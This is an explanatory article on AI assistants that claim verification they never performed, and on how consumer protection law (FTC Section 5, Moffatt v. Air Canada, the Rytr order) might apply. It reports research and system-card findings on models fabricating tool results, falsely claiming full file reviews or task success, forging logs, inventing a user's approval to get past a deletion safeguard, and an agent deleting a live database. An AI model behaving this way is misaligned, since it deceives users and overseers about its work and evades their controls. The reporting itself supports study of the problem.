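# Misleading implied claims of verification in AI assistant answers and consumer protection law

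## What it means for an assistant to claim it has checked something

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often say that they searched the web, read an attached contract or ran a program's tests to produce an answer. Sometimes they did not. The reader usually cannot tell, because the answer looks the same either way, and may go on to sign the contract or install the program. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and the legal question is whether that prohibition covers an assistant's claim to have made a check it did not make.

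A *verification claim* is any wording or presentation that conveys that a check was made, such as an inspection, a lookup or a test run. It is *unsupported* when the *activity log*, the system's record of what the software did and what came back, does not confirm it. This differs from a *hallucination*, which is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. The error in an unsupported verification claim is about how the answer was produced, so the answer itself can still be right.

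### How answers and tool calls work

Every assistant is built around a language model, a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. The developer first fits the model to a very large body of text, much of it written by people, and then trains it further so that its continuations read as helpful replies. This procedure does not consult a database or open a file. The model may reproduce the substance of a product recall that appeared in its training text, but it cannot reproduce one announced after training ended.

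To reach anything outside its text, the model needs tools, which are ordinary software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, that the developer connects to it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request, known as a *tool call*, that names a tool and supplies the inputs, for instance a recall search and a product's model number. Other code, on the customer's computers or on Anthropic's, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses the result as it continues writing, and the cycle may repeat many times before the user sees an answer.

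Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the steps from question to response in symbols. The model constructs a call *c* from the user's question *q*, the tool returns a payload *z*, and the model writes its response *y* from *q*, *c* and *z*. The activity log holds *c* and *z*, but the user generally reads only *y*. If the model makes no call, *c* and *z* do not exist, but the model can still produce the same *y*, because it generates a sentence about a search the same way it generates any other text.

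The clearest examples come from assistants that had no tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines programming chats from 2023 and 2024 between members of the public and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service that hosted the chats gave the models no web access, no file access and no means of running code, yet the models claimed to have done things they could not have done without them. One answer began "After reviewing the edge_tts library's communicate.py file on GitHub". In another, the model described its code as "tested against another website to ensure functionality". In a third chat, a user asked to see a program's output, and the model supplied some and presented it as the result of running the code.

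Those models are old, and current assistants usually have tools, but the behavior persists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a session in which the model edited a workflow for revenue reports and ran several checks on it. The model was also supposed to execute the workflow. It did not, but told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow immediately and it failed. This is a harder case than pure invention because the model did some real checking but overstated how far it went.

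Fluent wording does not help a reader tell whether an assistant has done the check it claims. Models learn from human writing, which is full of sentences like "I ran the tests and they pass". Most were presumably written by people who had run the tests, but a model can produce the same sentence without running any. A confident tone is no better evidence. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Even a file that seems to prove the work was done can be fabricated. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks) whose download tool was unavailable. In the deceptive cases, the agent made up the contents of the file it was supposed to download, saved them to the user's computer and reported success.

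The log is much better evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system for auditing agents in which a program checks whether a tool call was made. The program looks for the call among the events the auditor cited, and it searches every call on record before concluding that one is missing. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model, which receives only the claim and the cited source, without the auditor's earlier conversation. A company can therefore use its own records to establish, with little room for argument, that an assistant never queried a database, but deciding whether the assistant misdescribed what the database returned takes judgment.

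### Express claims, implied claims and marketing

An *express* verification claim states outright that a check was done, as in "I ran the tests" or "verified end-to-end". Because its meaning is explicit, it only remains to compare the words with the log.

An *implied* claim lets the reader infer a check that the answer doesn't state. A citation suggests that someone opened the source, and an exact figure suggests a document or measurement behind it. "No issues found" implies that someone looked for them. In an example from Anthropic, Claude was helping a user look for bugs in a new store for login credentials. Its written findings described the system's choice between two credentials of the same name as "indeterminate", but the test session meant to examine this contained no activity. When the user pushed back, Claude acknowledged that the word implied an observation, when in fact "we never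 looked".

How much checking a reader may fairly infer from an answer depends partly on the product. O'Brien and colleagues point out that chat services with similar interfaces differ in whether they can search the web or run code, and that this depends on how the company configured the service, so a reader cannot tell from the name of the underlying model alone. A plain factual statement suggests more checking when it comes from an assistant that its maker promotes as a search tool.

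That promotion, which includes launch posts, advertisements and app descriptions, contains its own claims about the product in general, made before any particular answer exists. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic tells customers that the models "can work autonomously for longer than any previous Claude models". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency in the United States, refers to such claims in a 2026 release on AI as "explicit and implicit representations made to consumers" about the tasks that AI systems suit. A company is clearly the author of its own advertising, but it is far more open to dispute whether it is also the author of a sentence that its model generated for one user and that no employee read.

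### A second-hand car seat

Suppose a parent gets a used child car seat and asks an assistant whether the manufacturer has recalled it. The parent gives the model number and date of manufacture from the label. The *Used Car Seat Safety Checklist* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tells buyers they need both to find out about a recall. The assistant has a tool that can search a recall database, and it could answer in five ways.

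| Variant | What the parent reads | What the activity log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I checked the recall database. This seat has not been recalled." | No lookup |
| B | "It has not been recalled." | No lookup |
| C | "It has not been recalled," with a link to a recall page | No record of opening the page |
| D | "None found." | A lookup that returned an empty or out-of-date result |
| E | "I have not looked this up." | No lookup |

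The example leaves open whether the seat is under recall, because that does not affect whether a claim to have checked is false. Variant A contains a false statement even if the seat is sound.

Variant B contains no such statement, and it may be true. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports experiments that separate whether a conclusion is true from whether the model had enough information to support it. The model saw a problem with one necessary piece of information missing. A separate program tried every permitted value for the missing piece and worked out the right answer for each. If the answers differed but the model had still presented its conclusion as established, the program recorded an unsupported claim. In some pairs of cases, the model saw identical information, so the same conclusion could be right by luck in one and wrong in the other. The parent who reads variant B is in a similar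 position. If the assistant didn't look anything up, the sentence would read the same whether or not a recall had come out last month.

Variant C adds a web address, which looks like evidence, but a model can generate an address without visiting it. In one of the chats that O'Brien and colleagues examined, the model offered a link to a supposed screenshot of a program's output, but the link led to no image. The parent's link might well lead to the genuine recall page, which would make the answer more useful because the parent could open it. The link would still imply that the model had read the page when it had not.

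In variant D the assistant did look something up, and whether "none found" misleads depends on what the lookup returned. In some of Sethi and colleagues' tests, the tool returned a status of "ok", no data, and a message that the query had run and returned no rows. For a car seat, that could mean that there is no recall, or that the parent mistyped the model number. Stale data can also mislead, since last year's copy of the database cannot show this year's recalls. In tests chiefly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, Sethi and colleagues found that false answers occurred mostly when the tool's result did not signal a problem. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model nearly always reported the failure. Incomplete results can also lead to false answers. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search that displayed the first 20 of 4,772 matching documents, after which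 the answer stated that the archive contained exactly 20 and that the search had returned them all.

Variant E is the honest baseline. Buckle Up NC, a child passenger safety program in North Carolina, advises against using a seat if its recall status cannot be determined. A parent who follows that advice would put the seat aside after reading variant E, at least until someone had checked its recall status, but might strap a child into it after reading any of the others.

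### The law in outline

Section 5 of the FTC Act bars businesses from "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." The FTC (1983) set out a three-element test for deception in its Policy Statement on Deception, which it sent to Congress over the dissent of two commissioners. The agency was still applying that test in 2016 (FTC, 2016).

First, there must be a representation, an omission or a practice. Representations can be express or implied. An omission counts when the seller withholds information that a reader needs to avoid being misled, although the FTC says some omissions are lawful even where disclosure would have helped. Second, the representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually deceived, and if a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable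 for the false one. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product or service. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

A deception claim does not require proof of intent to deceive, so it does not depend on whether a language model can have intentions. Phrasing the answer as an opinion ("I believe there is no recall") does not necessarily avoid liability. According to the FTC, an opinion is actionable if it misrepresents the speaker's basis for it.

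Every US state has its own deceptive-practices statute, enforced by the state attorney general. Most of these statutes also let consumers sue, which Section 5 does not. Many state courts look to FTC decisions for guidance, though the details vary a good deal by state.

In the European Union, the corresponding law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into national law. It prohibits misleading actions and omissions by traders. A practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is likely to cause that consumer to take a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have taken. Literally correct information can still mislead through its overall presentation.

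For an unsupported verification claim to count as deception under Section 5, five premises have to hold:

1. The answer reported a check that did not take place, or that did not go as far as the answer conveyed.
2. The company made the statement, in the eyes of the law, even though its software composed the words.
3. The answer conveyed a check to a reasonable reader, whether expressly or through the *net impression*, the overall message of the whole presentation.
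4. The answer was likely to mislead users about something that mattered to their choices. Part of the difficulty is to say which product the choice concerns, the car seat or the assistant.
5. No disclaimer, such as a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes, corrected the false impression.

The variants leave different premises open to dispute. With "I checked the recall database", the first and third premises are easy to establish, so a company would have to dispute that it authored the sentence or rely on its disclaimer. The flat "it has not been recalled" depends almost entirely on the third premise, because a reader might take it as a report of a lookup or as something the model learned in training. The unopened link strengthens the inference that someone consulted a source. With "none found", the dispute is about the first premise and how much of a check an empty or outdated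 result amounts to.

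## How often assistants report checks they did not make

Published figures for how often a model misreports its own work depend heavily on the test. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, they range from 0.20% to 39%. The low figure is Anthropic's, for the share of training episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked the model to review large sets of files. In 39 of 100 reviews, it claimed to have read every file when it had left at least one unread.

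Neither number measures how often ordinary users receive unsupported verification claims. Measuring that would require comparing a random sample of everyday sessions with their activity logs. Most researchers have instead created conditions that make a false report likely, or collected incidents that users had already complained about. Their results are still relevant to the first premise of a deception claim, that an answer misreported a check, because they show the circumstances in which this happens.

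### When the tool returns nothing usable

In variant D of the car seat example, the assistant looks up the recall and gets an empty or outdated result. Sethi and colleagues built their benchmark around cases like this. They wrote 1,024 test items set in 16 invented company systems, covering matters such as banking, flights and medical results. Each item asked for one exact value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The researchers forced the model to call the tool and returned one of eight kinds of unusable result, no matter how often it retried. The main analysis covers 688 items. It leaves out the other 336 because their questions turned out to ask for something the tool was never meant to provide, so the model could truthfully have refused on that ground.

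A second model sorted the responses. An *honest report* withheld the value and blamed the failed lookup, while a *hedged* response gave a value with a warning. A *fabrication* gave a value with no warning. An *unfaithful refusal* withheld the value but invented a reason, such as a policy against disclosing balances. The dishonest rate is (*F* + *U*) / *N*, where *F* is the number of fabrications, *U* the number of unfaithful refusals and *N* the number of items. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, working under a short prompt of the kind a business might write, it came to 14.10%, or 97 of 688. It varied widely with the kind of failure:

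| What the tool returned | Status the model saw | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0% |
| Response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The overall figure of 14.10% is the average across eight equally common kinds of failure, two of which never produced a dishonest answer. Without those two it would be 18.8%. Real tools fail in other proportions, so the figure does not apply to any actual product. The count of fabrications also includes answers that simply repeat the damaged value, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which would fool few readers. The gap between failures that the tool reported and failures that the model had to notice is stronger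 evidence. It appeared under all four prompts for which the researchers gave results by kind of failure, though they gave those results only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sethi and colleagues also found that only one of 5,111 responses gave a value together with a warning.

The researchers then tried to lower the rate by changing the prompt. The original prompt contained an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned. The dishonest rate fell to 4.51% when they replaced this with an instruction to verify the result first, and to 6.54% when they kept it and added a similar instruction. The most effective change was requiring the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", which reduced the rate to 0.87%, or six responses. Ninety-two items improved and one got worse.

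Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. They checked nine frameworks (ready-made software for building agents), and none told the model what to do when a tool fails. The dishonest rate was 24.67% under the prompt supplied with one of them, CrewAI. Adding the status line to CrewAI's prompt lowered the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on domains the researchers had held back for testing. Because every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, the figures do not show how often the added line would lead a model to report a failure when the tool had worked.

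### When the assistant skips the check

A model may also answer without making an available lookup. *Why Didn't It Check?* measured this in two models running on local computers. Each prompt showed a table of five candidates with one decisive entry marked as not supplied. It defined a missing entry as "unknown", forbade assumptions and offered a single tool call that would reveal the entry. Qwen3-32B made the call in 469 of 512 responses. It answered without calling in 39, and in 33 of those it presented a candidate as established. The other model, Gemma 4, made the call in all 512 of its responses.

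The 33 unsupported claims came from 31 prompts, each of which the researcher had run twice. For 29 of those prompts, only one of the two runs produced an unsupported claim. Someone who tries to confirm a user's complaint by asking the assistant the same question may therefore get an answer without such a claim.

The researcher then returned to the point where the model had made each of the 33 claims and supplied a tool response. The model withdrew all 33 claims when the response contradicted them and kept all 33 when the response supported them. A response of the same format and length but with no information had no effect. *Why Didn't It Check?* attributes the problem to the decision to answer without looking, since the model used the evidence correctly once it had it. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, a program detected 21 unsupported claims and forced a lookup for each. Ten had been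 wrong and 11 right by luck, so an audit that looked only for wrong answers would have missed more than half of the unsupported claims. The tasks were artificial, and two model setups cannot represent the assistants people use.

Smyth and colleagues tested longer tasks on newer models. They ran 12 models through five kinds of file review, including a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a planning brief for a software team. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line products. Nothing in the setup was broken, and each model could handle the text of all the files at once. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

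By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 reviews, or 67.9%. In 409 of the 774, the agent explicitly claimed complete coverage. In 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted that the review was partial. False claims and silence together made 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misleading.

The difference between false claims and silence matters legally, and the balance between them varies by product. Of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews, 39 contained an express false claim and one was silent about the gap. Of the 82 from xAI's Grok 4.6, eight contained an express false claim and 54 were silent. An express claim can be shown to be false just by comparing it with the log, but silence raises the further question of whether a report that mentions no gap conveys a full review.

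Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but they told the user that some material remained unread. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other tasks. They designed the scenarios to be demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

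*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines a related error, in which an agent tells a customer that a task is done when the company's database shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that is not in the database. The study covered 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations.

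The same caution applies to a second benchmark, in which agents operate personal apps. Advani reports a much higher rate of false success there, 75.8%, but this counts only failed runs in which the agent had explicitly recorded an outcome, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are old. In the customer-service conversations, false success made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system independently. Advani offers only a hypothesis that agents make fewer false claims to customers who can check, because the evidence comes from one domain that may differ in other ways.

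### Invented runs and forged evidence

An agent that overstates a review has usually done some of it, but in the most serious cases a model describes a calculation or test that never ran. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, searched for such cases in answers to 436 textbook problems. The models either worked in prose or wrote a program, which the researchers' system then ran. Software scanned the stored answers of eight model setups for statements that a machine had already done the calculation and returned a result. It flagged 26 answers, and after two automated reviewers screened them, two experts confirmed ten as fabricated.

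Eight of the ten fabrications came from ClimateGPT, a pair of models specialized in climate questions, and two came from the relatively small Qwen-3.6-27B. The audit found none in the leading models. Ten is a minimum, because the search relied on particular wording and did not cover the models' reasoning. The audit shows that the behavior exists and can recur, since two of the fabrications appeared identically in separate runs, but it does not show how common the behavior is.

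Stronger models misreported their methods more subtly. One problem required using a set of coefficients known as Turner's to work out how a plume of pollution would spread. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its program used a different set. Ran and colleagues point out that such an answer only looks compliant. A log showing that the program ran would not expose this error, so someone would have to read the code to find it.

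Incidents from actual use show similar behavior. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They used three language models to narrow these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The reviewers labeled 86 as false reports of an action or investigation, 53 as forged evidence such as fake logs, and 50 as false assurance, meaning flawed or unverified work presented with authority. An incident can have several labels, so the counts may overlap.

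In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing existing code, but the model altered a configuration file. When the developer objected, the model said it had undone the change and that a comparison of the two versions showed no differences, although the changes were still there. In another incident, an agent that had caused a crash invented a project history that shifted the blame. Al Hasan and Biswas use words such as "deception" to describe how the output appeared, without making claims about the model's intent. This suits a legal test that does not require intent.

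These counts cannot give a rate either, because users file reports when they notice a problem. If an assistant falsely claims to have tested code that happens to work, the user has nothing to report. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions that comes closer to ordinary use. In that study, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior, but this figure is also a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

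### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI now test for false reports before releasing a model and publish the results in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany a release. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a classifier that searches training episodes for final reports that contradict what the model did. On training tasks common to several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses many others, and training tasks differ from customers' requests. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model misleads people.

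In another Anthropic test, the model must summarize a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that quotes from Anthropic's card of June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. This large improvement seems hard to reconcile with Fable 5's 39 false claims in 100 file reviews. The reason may be that a failed test is visible in the session, whereas nothing alerts the model to a file it never opened. If so, both results would fit the pattern that Sethi and colleagues found, in which reports are honest when something signals the failure and false when nothing does.

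Developers also monitor real use by their own staff. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the June card, describes six recurring failure patterns from an account covering 886 internal sessions, including Mythos 5 skipping verification steps that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In the September card, Anthropic describes a session in which a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user granting it. Anthropic classes this with other attempts to get around restrictions, which it found in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

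OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two tests that correspond closely to unsupported verification claims. One looks for misleading final reports in coding tasks, including false reports of verification. The other gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, makes the search tool unavailable and records whether the model acknowledges that it is missing. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to acknowledge the missing search tool ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage dishonesty. The ratios are good evidence that the newer model is more honest under these conditions, but they do not predict what ChatGPT users will see.

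### Why models report checks they did not make

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a false claim to have finished can score as high as real work, and an honest note that some files remain unread might even lower the score. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may explain their results, though they did not test it. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have taught it to distinguish doing the work from reporting it done, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

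OpenAI said that o3, an earlier model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. But Smyth and colleagues reported that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, so the remedy either did not carry over to the newer models or did not extend to this kind of work.

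Advani's experiments show that automated graders can easily make this mistake. Five language models read customer-service transcripts and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges took confident closing messages as a sign that the work was done. A developer who used judges like these in training would risk rewarding the sentences that mislead customers.

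The evidence for missing failure states is more direct, because the dishonest rate fell when Sethi and colleagues added one instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. But missing failure states cannot be the whole explanation. The file-review prompts invited the agent to describe the scope of its work, an obvious place to mention unread files, and most agents that had unread files to report still did not mention them.

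Delegation adds another source of error. Many agents can hand parts of a job to *subagents*, further instances of a model that work separately and send back their results. In an additional experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required delegation in some runs and prohibited it in others. Delegation increased the number of files read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An investigator would therefore need the subagents' logs as well as the main agent's to establish whether a check took place.

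Citations can also mislead because some products may add links after the model has written its answer, by searching for pages that match its sentences. Like the link in variant C, such a link does not show that the model read the page. None of the studies described here tested whether cited pages support the sentences that cite them, so they provide no rate for variant C.

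## Whether an assistant's answer is a statement by the company

An activity log can show that an assistant never searched the recall database it claimed to have checked. The company that runs the assistant can accept this and still deny that it made the claim. Its employees did not write the claim or see it before the parent did, and the software might word its answer differently if the parent asked again. Section 5 governs a company's own representations and practices, so an enforcer has to attribute the claim to the company before the log is useful.

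### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced bereavement fare. A chatbot on the site said that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied within a week. Air Canada did not allow retroactive applications, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with that rule. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

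Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot, in effect, as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The linked page did not excuse Air Canada, since customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

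Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada had also argued its case badly. It did not say why it thought it was not liable, explain how the chatbot worked, or produce the contract terms it relied on. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The step may be even smaller, because the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the chatbot may only have repeated text that a person had written for it.

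The reasoning is still useful for verification claims. The FTC would not have to prove carelessness or a loss caused by reliance, as Moffatt did. The chatbot misdescribed Air Canada's own refund terms, which the airline knew better than any customer. "I checked the recall database" also describes the company's own service, and the company has the log that would show whether it is true. An assistant's mistake about the date of a battle would be much harder to treat as the company's statement about its own affairs.

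### Agents, tools and intent

Businesses are already responsible for statements that no manager approved, such as a salesperson's promise in a showroom. An assistant is not a person, so the law of employers and employees applies to it only by analogy. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson prefers to call AI agents tools. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he said at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that nobody asks what should happen to a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

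Ferguson spoke after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, interpreted his remarks as accusing companies of using human-like language about agents to escape liability. The column also quotes Ferguson as saying that "audit trails tell the real story". *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he meant companies had described systems as acting beyond human control when records later showed that the systems were following someone's instructions.

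These were conference remarks with no legal force, and they apply only partly to a false claim of verification. Nobody instructs an assistant to report a search it did not make. The parent with the car seat asked for a real answer, and the assistant's developer presumably wanted it to give one. Brinsa describes a similar difficulty with the remarks. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds, although its written rules were meant to prevent such actions. Brinsa holds responsible the people who gave the agent access to credentials that allowed it to delete the data.

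For an assistant's answers, design is the equivalent of access. The company chooses the model and the standing instructions, and decides whether software checks the answer against the log before the user sees it. The status line that Sethi and colleagues added to their prompt eliminated nearly all the dishonest responses. A company that can reduce false claims that much has considerable control over them, even if it cannot predict a particular sentence.

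Deception under Section 5 does not require intent, so an enforcer need not find an employee who meant to mislead the parent. Intent can be an obstacle under other laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified in the Senate that hacking statutes are poorly equipped to deal with autonomous agents. The main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and it may be impossible to identify anyone who intended what an agent did.

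### Prompts, ownership and advertising

A company can also argue that the answer belongs to the user who prompted it. OpenAI argued something like this in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to open a link to a lawsuit and describe it. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After further queries it described the suit, and falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights group. OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which give users the rights to their outputs and responsibility for them. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool".

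The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but OpenAI won it in May 2025. Walters sued over harm to his reputation, and the journalist found within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue and never published them. The result has little bearing on Section 5, because consumer protection law is concerned with the person who reads the answer.

The drafting-tool argument is persuasive when a user asks for text to send under the user's own name. If a manufacturer asks for a brochure that says "we tested every unit", the manufacturer makes that claim when it publishes the brochure. The argument is much less persuasive when the assistant reports on its own work. The parent's question set the subject of the answer, but the parent didn't tell the assistant that a lookup had taken place and couldn't have known whether one had. A term assigning ownership of the text doesn't change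 what the company's product told its customer. There will be exceptions, such as when a user asks the assistant to play a mechanic who has just inspected the seat.

Another objection is that an answer inside a service is not advertising. Recent enforcement gives this some support. DiResta (2026) reviews the FTC's AI cases in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The cases the agency has continued to pursue concern what companies told customers about their products, such as how accurate an AI detector was. None concerns a sentence that a model generated for one user. According to DiResta, the FTC also said in a proposed policy statement of July 2026 that incorrect outputs do not by themselves necessarily raise an issue under Section 5.

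But Section 5 covers deceptive acts or practices "in or affecting commerce", not just advertising. If a garage writes "brakes inspected" on an invoice for an inspection it skipped, it misleads the customer even though the sale is over. An unsupported verification claim is closer to that invoice than to an ordinary wrong output. An assistant that reports a search it never made misdescribes the service the customer received, which is different from searching properly and misreading the result. The FTC could use this distinction to act on verification claims without making companies liable for every error, but it has yet to test it. A state may get to the broader question first. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI for deceptive practices on June 1, 2026 (George Mason University, 2026).

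### The Rytr order

Ferguson's comparison of AI with ordinary tools dates from a case in which it helped the AI company, Rytr. Rytr sells a writing service that could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive others with false reviews, and that offering the service was unfair. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented with Melissa Holyoak. In December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, the FTC voted 2–0, with Rytr's consent, to set aside the settlement order.

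The deception charge rested on a doctrine called *means and instrumentalities*, under which a company that supplies the means of deception can be liable for what someone else does with them. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency listed three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
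- The company supplies a product that is inherently deceptive.
- The company knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The FTC found that Rytr had not created deceptive marketing material and that its service had honest uses, such as drafting a genuine review. Records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint against Rytr did not allege that the company knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint did not adequately allege substantial injury or show that any harm outweighed the benefits. The FTC also concluded that the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to White House policy. It quoted Ferguson's dissent, which warned that the theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards.

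Most of this reasoning does not apply to an assistant that misinforms its own user. The FTC accused Rytr of helping its subscribers deceive third parties, and Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* notes the dissenters' point that the complaint alleged no misrepresentation by Rytr itself. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reads the reversal as protecting neutral toolmakers from liability for what consumers do with their tools. The parent asking about a car seat has not misused anything and is the person the answer misleads. If the answer is the company's own statement, the FTC does not need the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine. The pencil comparison fails for the same reason, since an assistant can itself tell the user that it has checked a database.

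The order could still make a case harder in practice. The FTC criticized the Rytr complaint for failing to identify a single false review that anyone had used. The deception test requires only that a statement be likely to mislead, but commissioners who made that criticism would probably want logs of real conversations before acting against an assistant. They would also ask what a case might cost AI developers. The order does not rule out a case, because the FTC said it would continue to act against those who deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do.

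### The model's developer and the business that deploys it

OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and offers the product to the public, so its answers could be attributed to only one company. Many assistants involve at least two companies. A car seat retailer might put a chatbot on its website that uses another company's model and searches a recall database the retailer maintains. The retailer is then the *deployer*, and a parent using the chatbot sees the answer under the retailer's name. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, where the tribunal did not ask who had built Air Canada's chatbot, the retailer is responsible for the answer.

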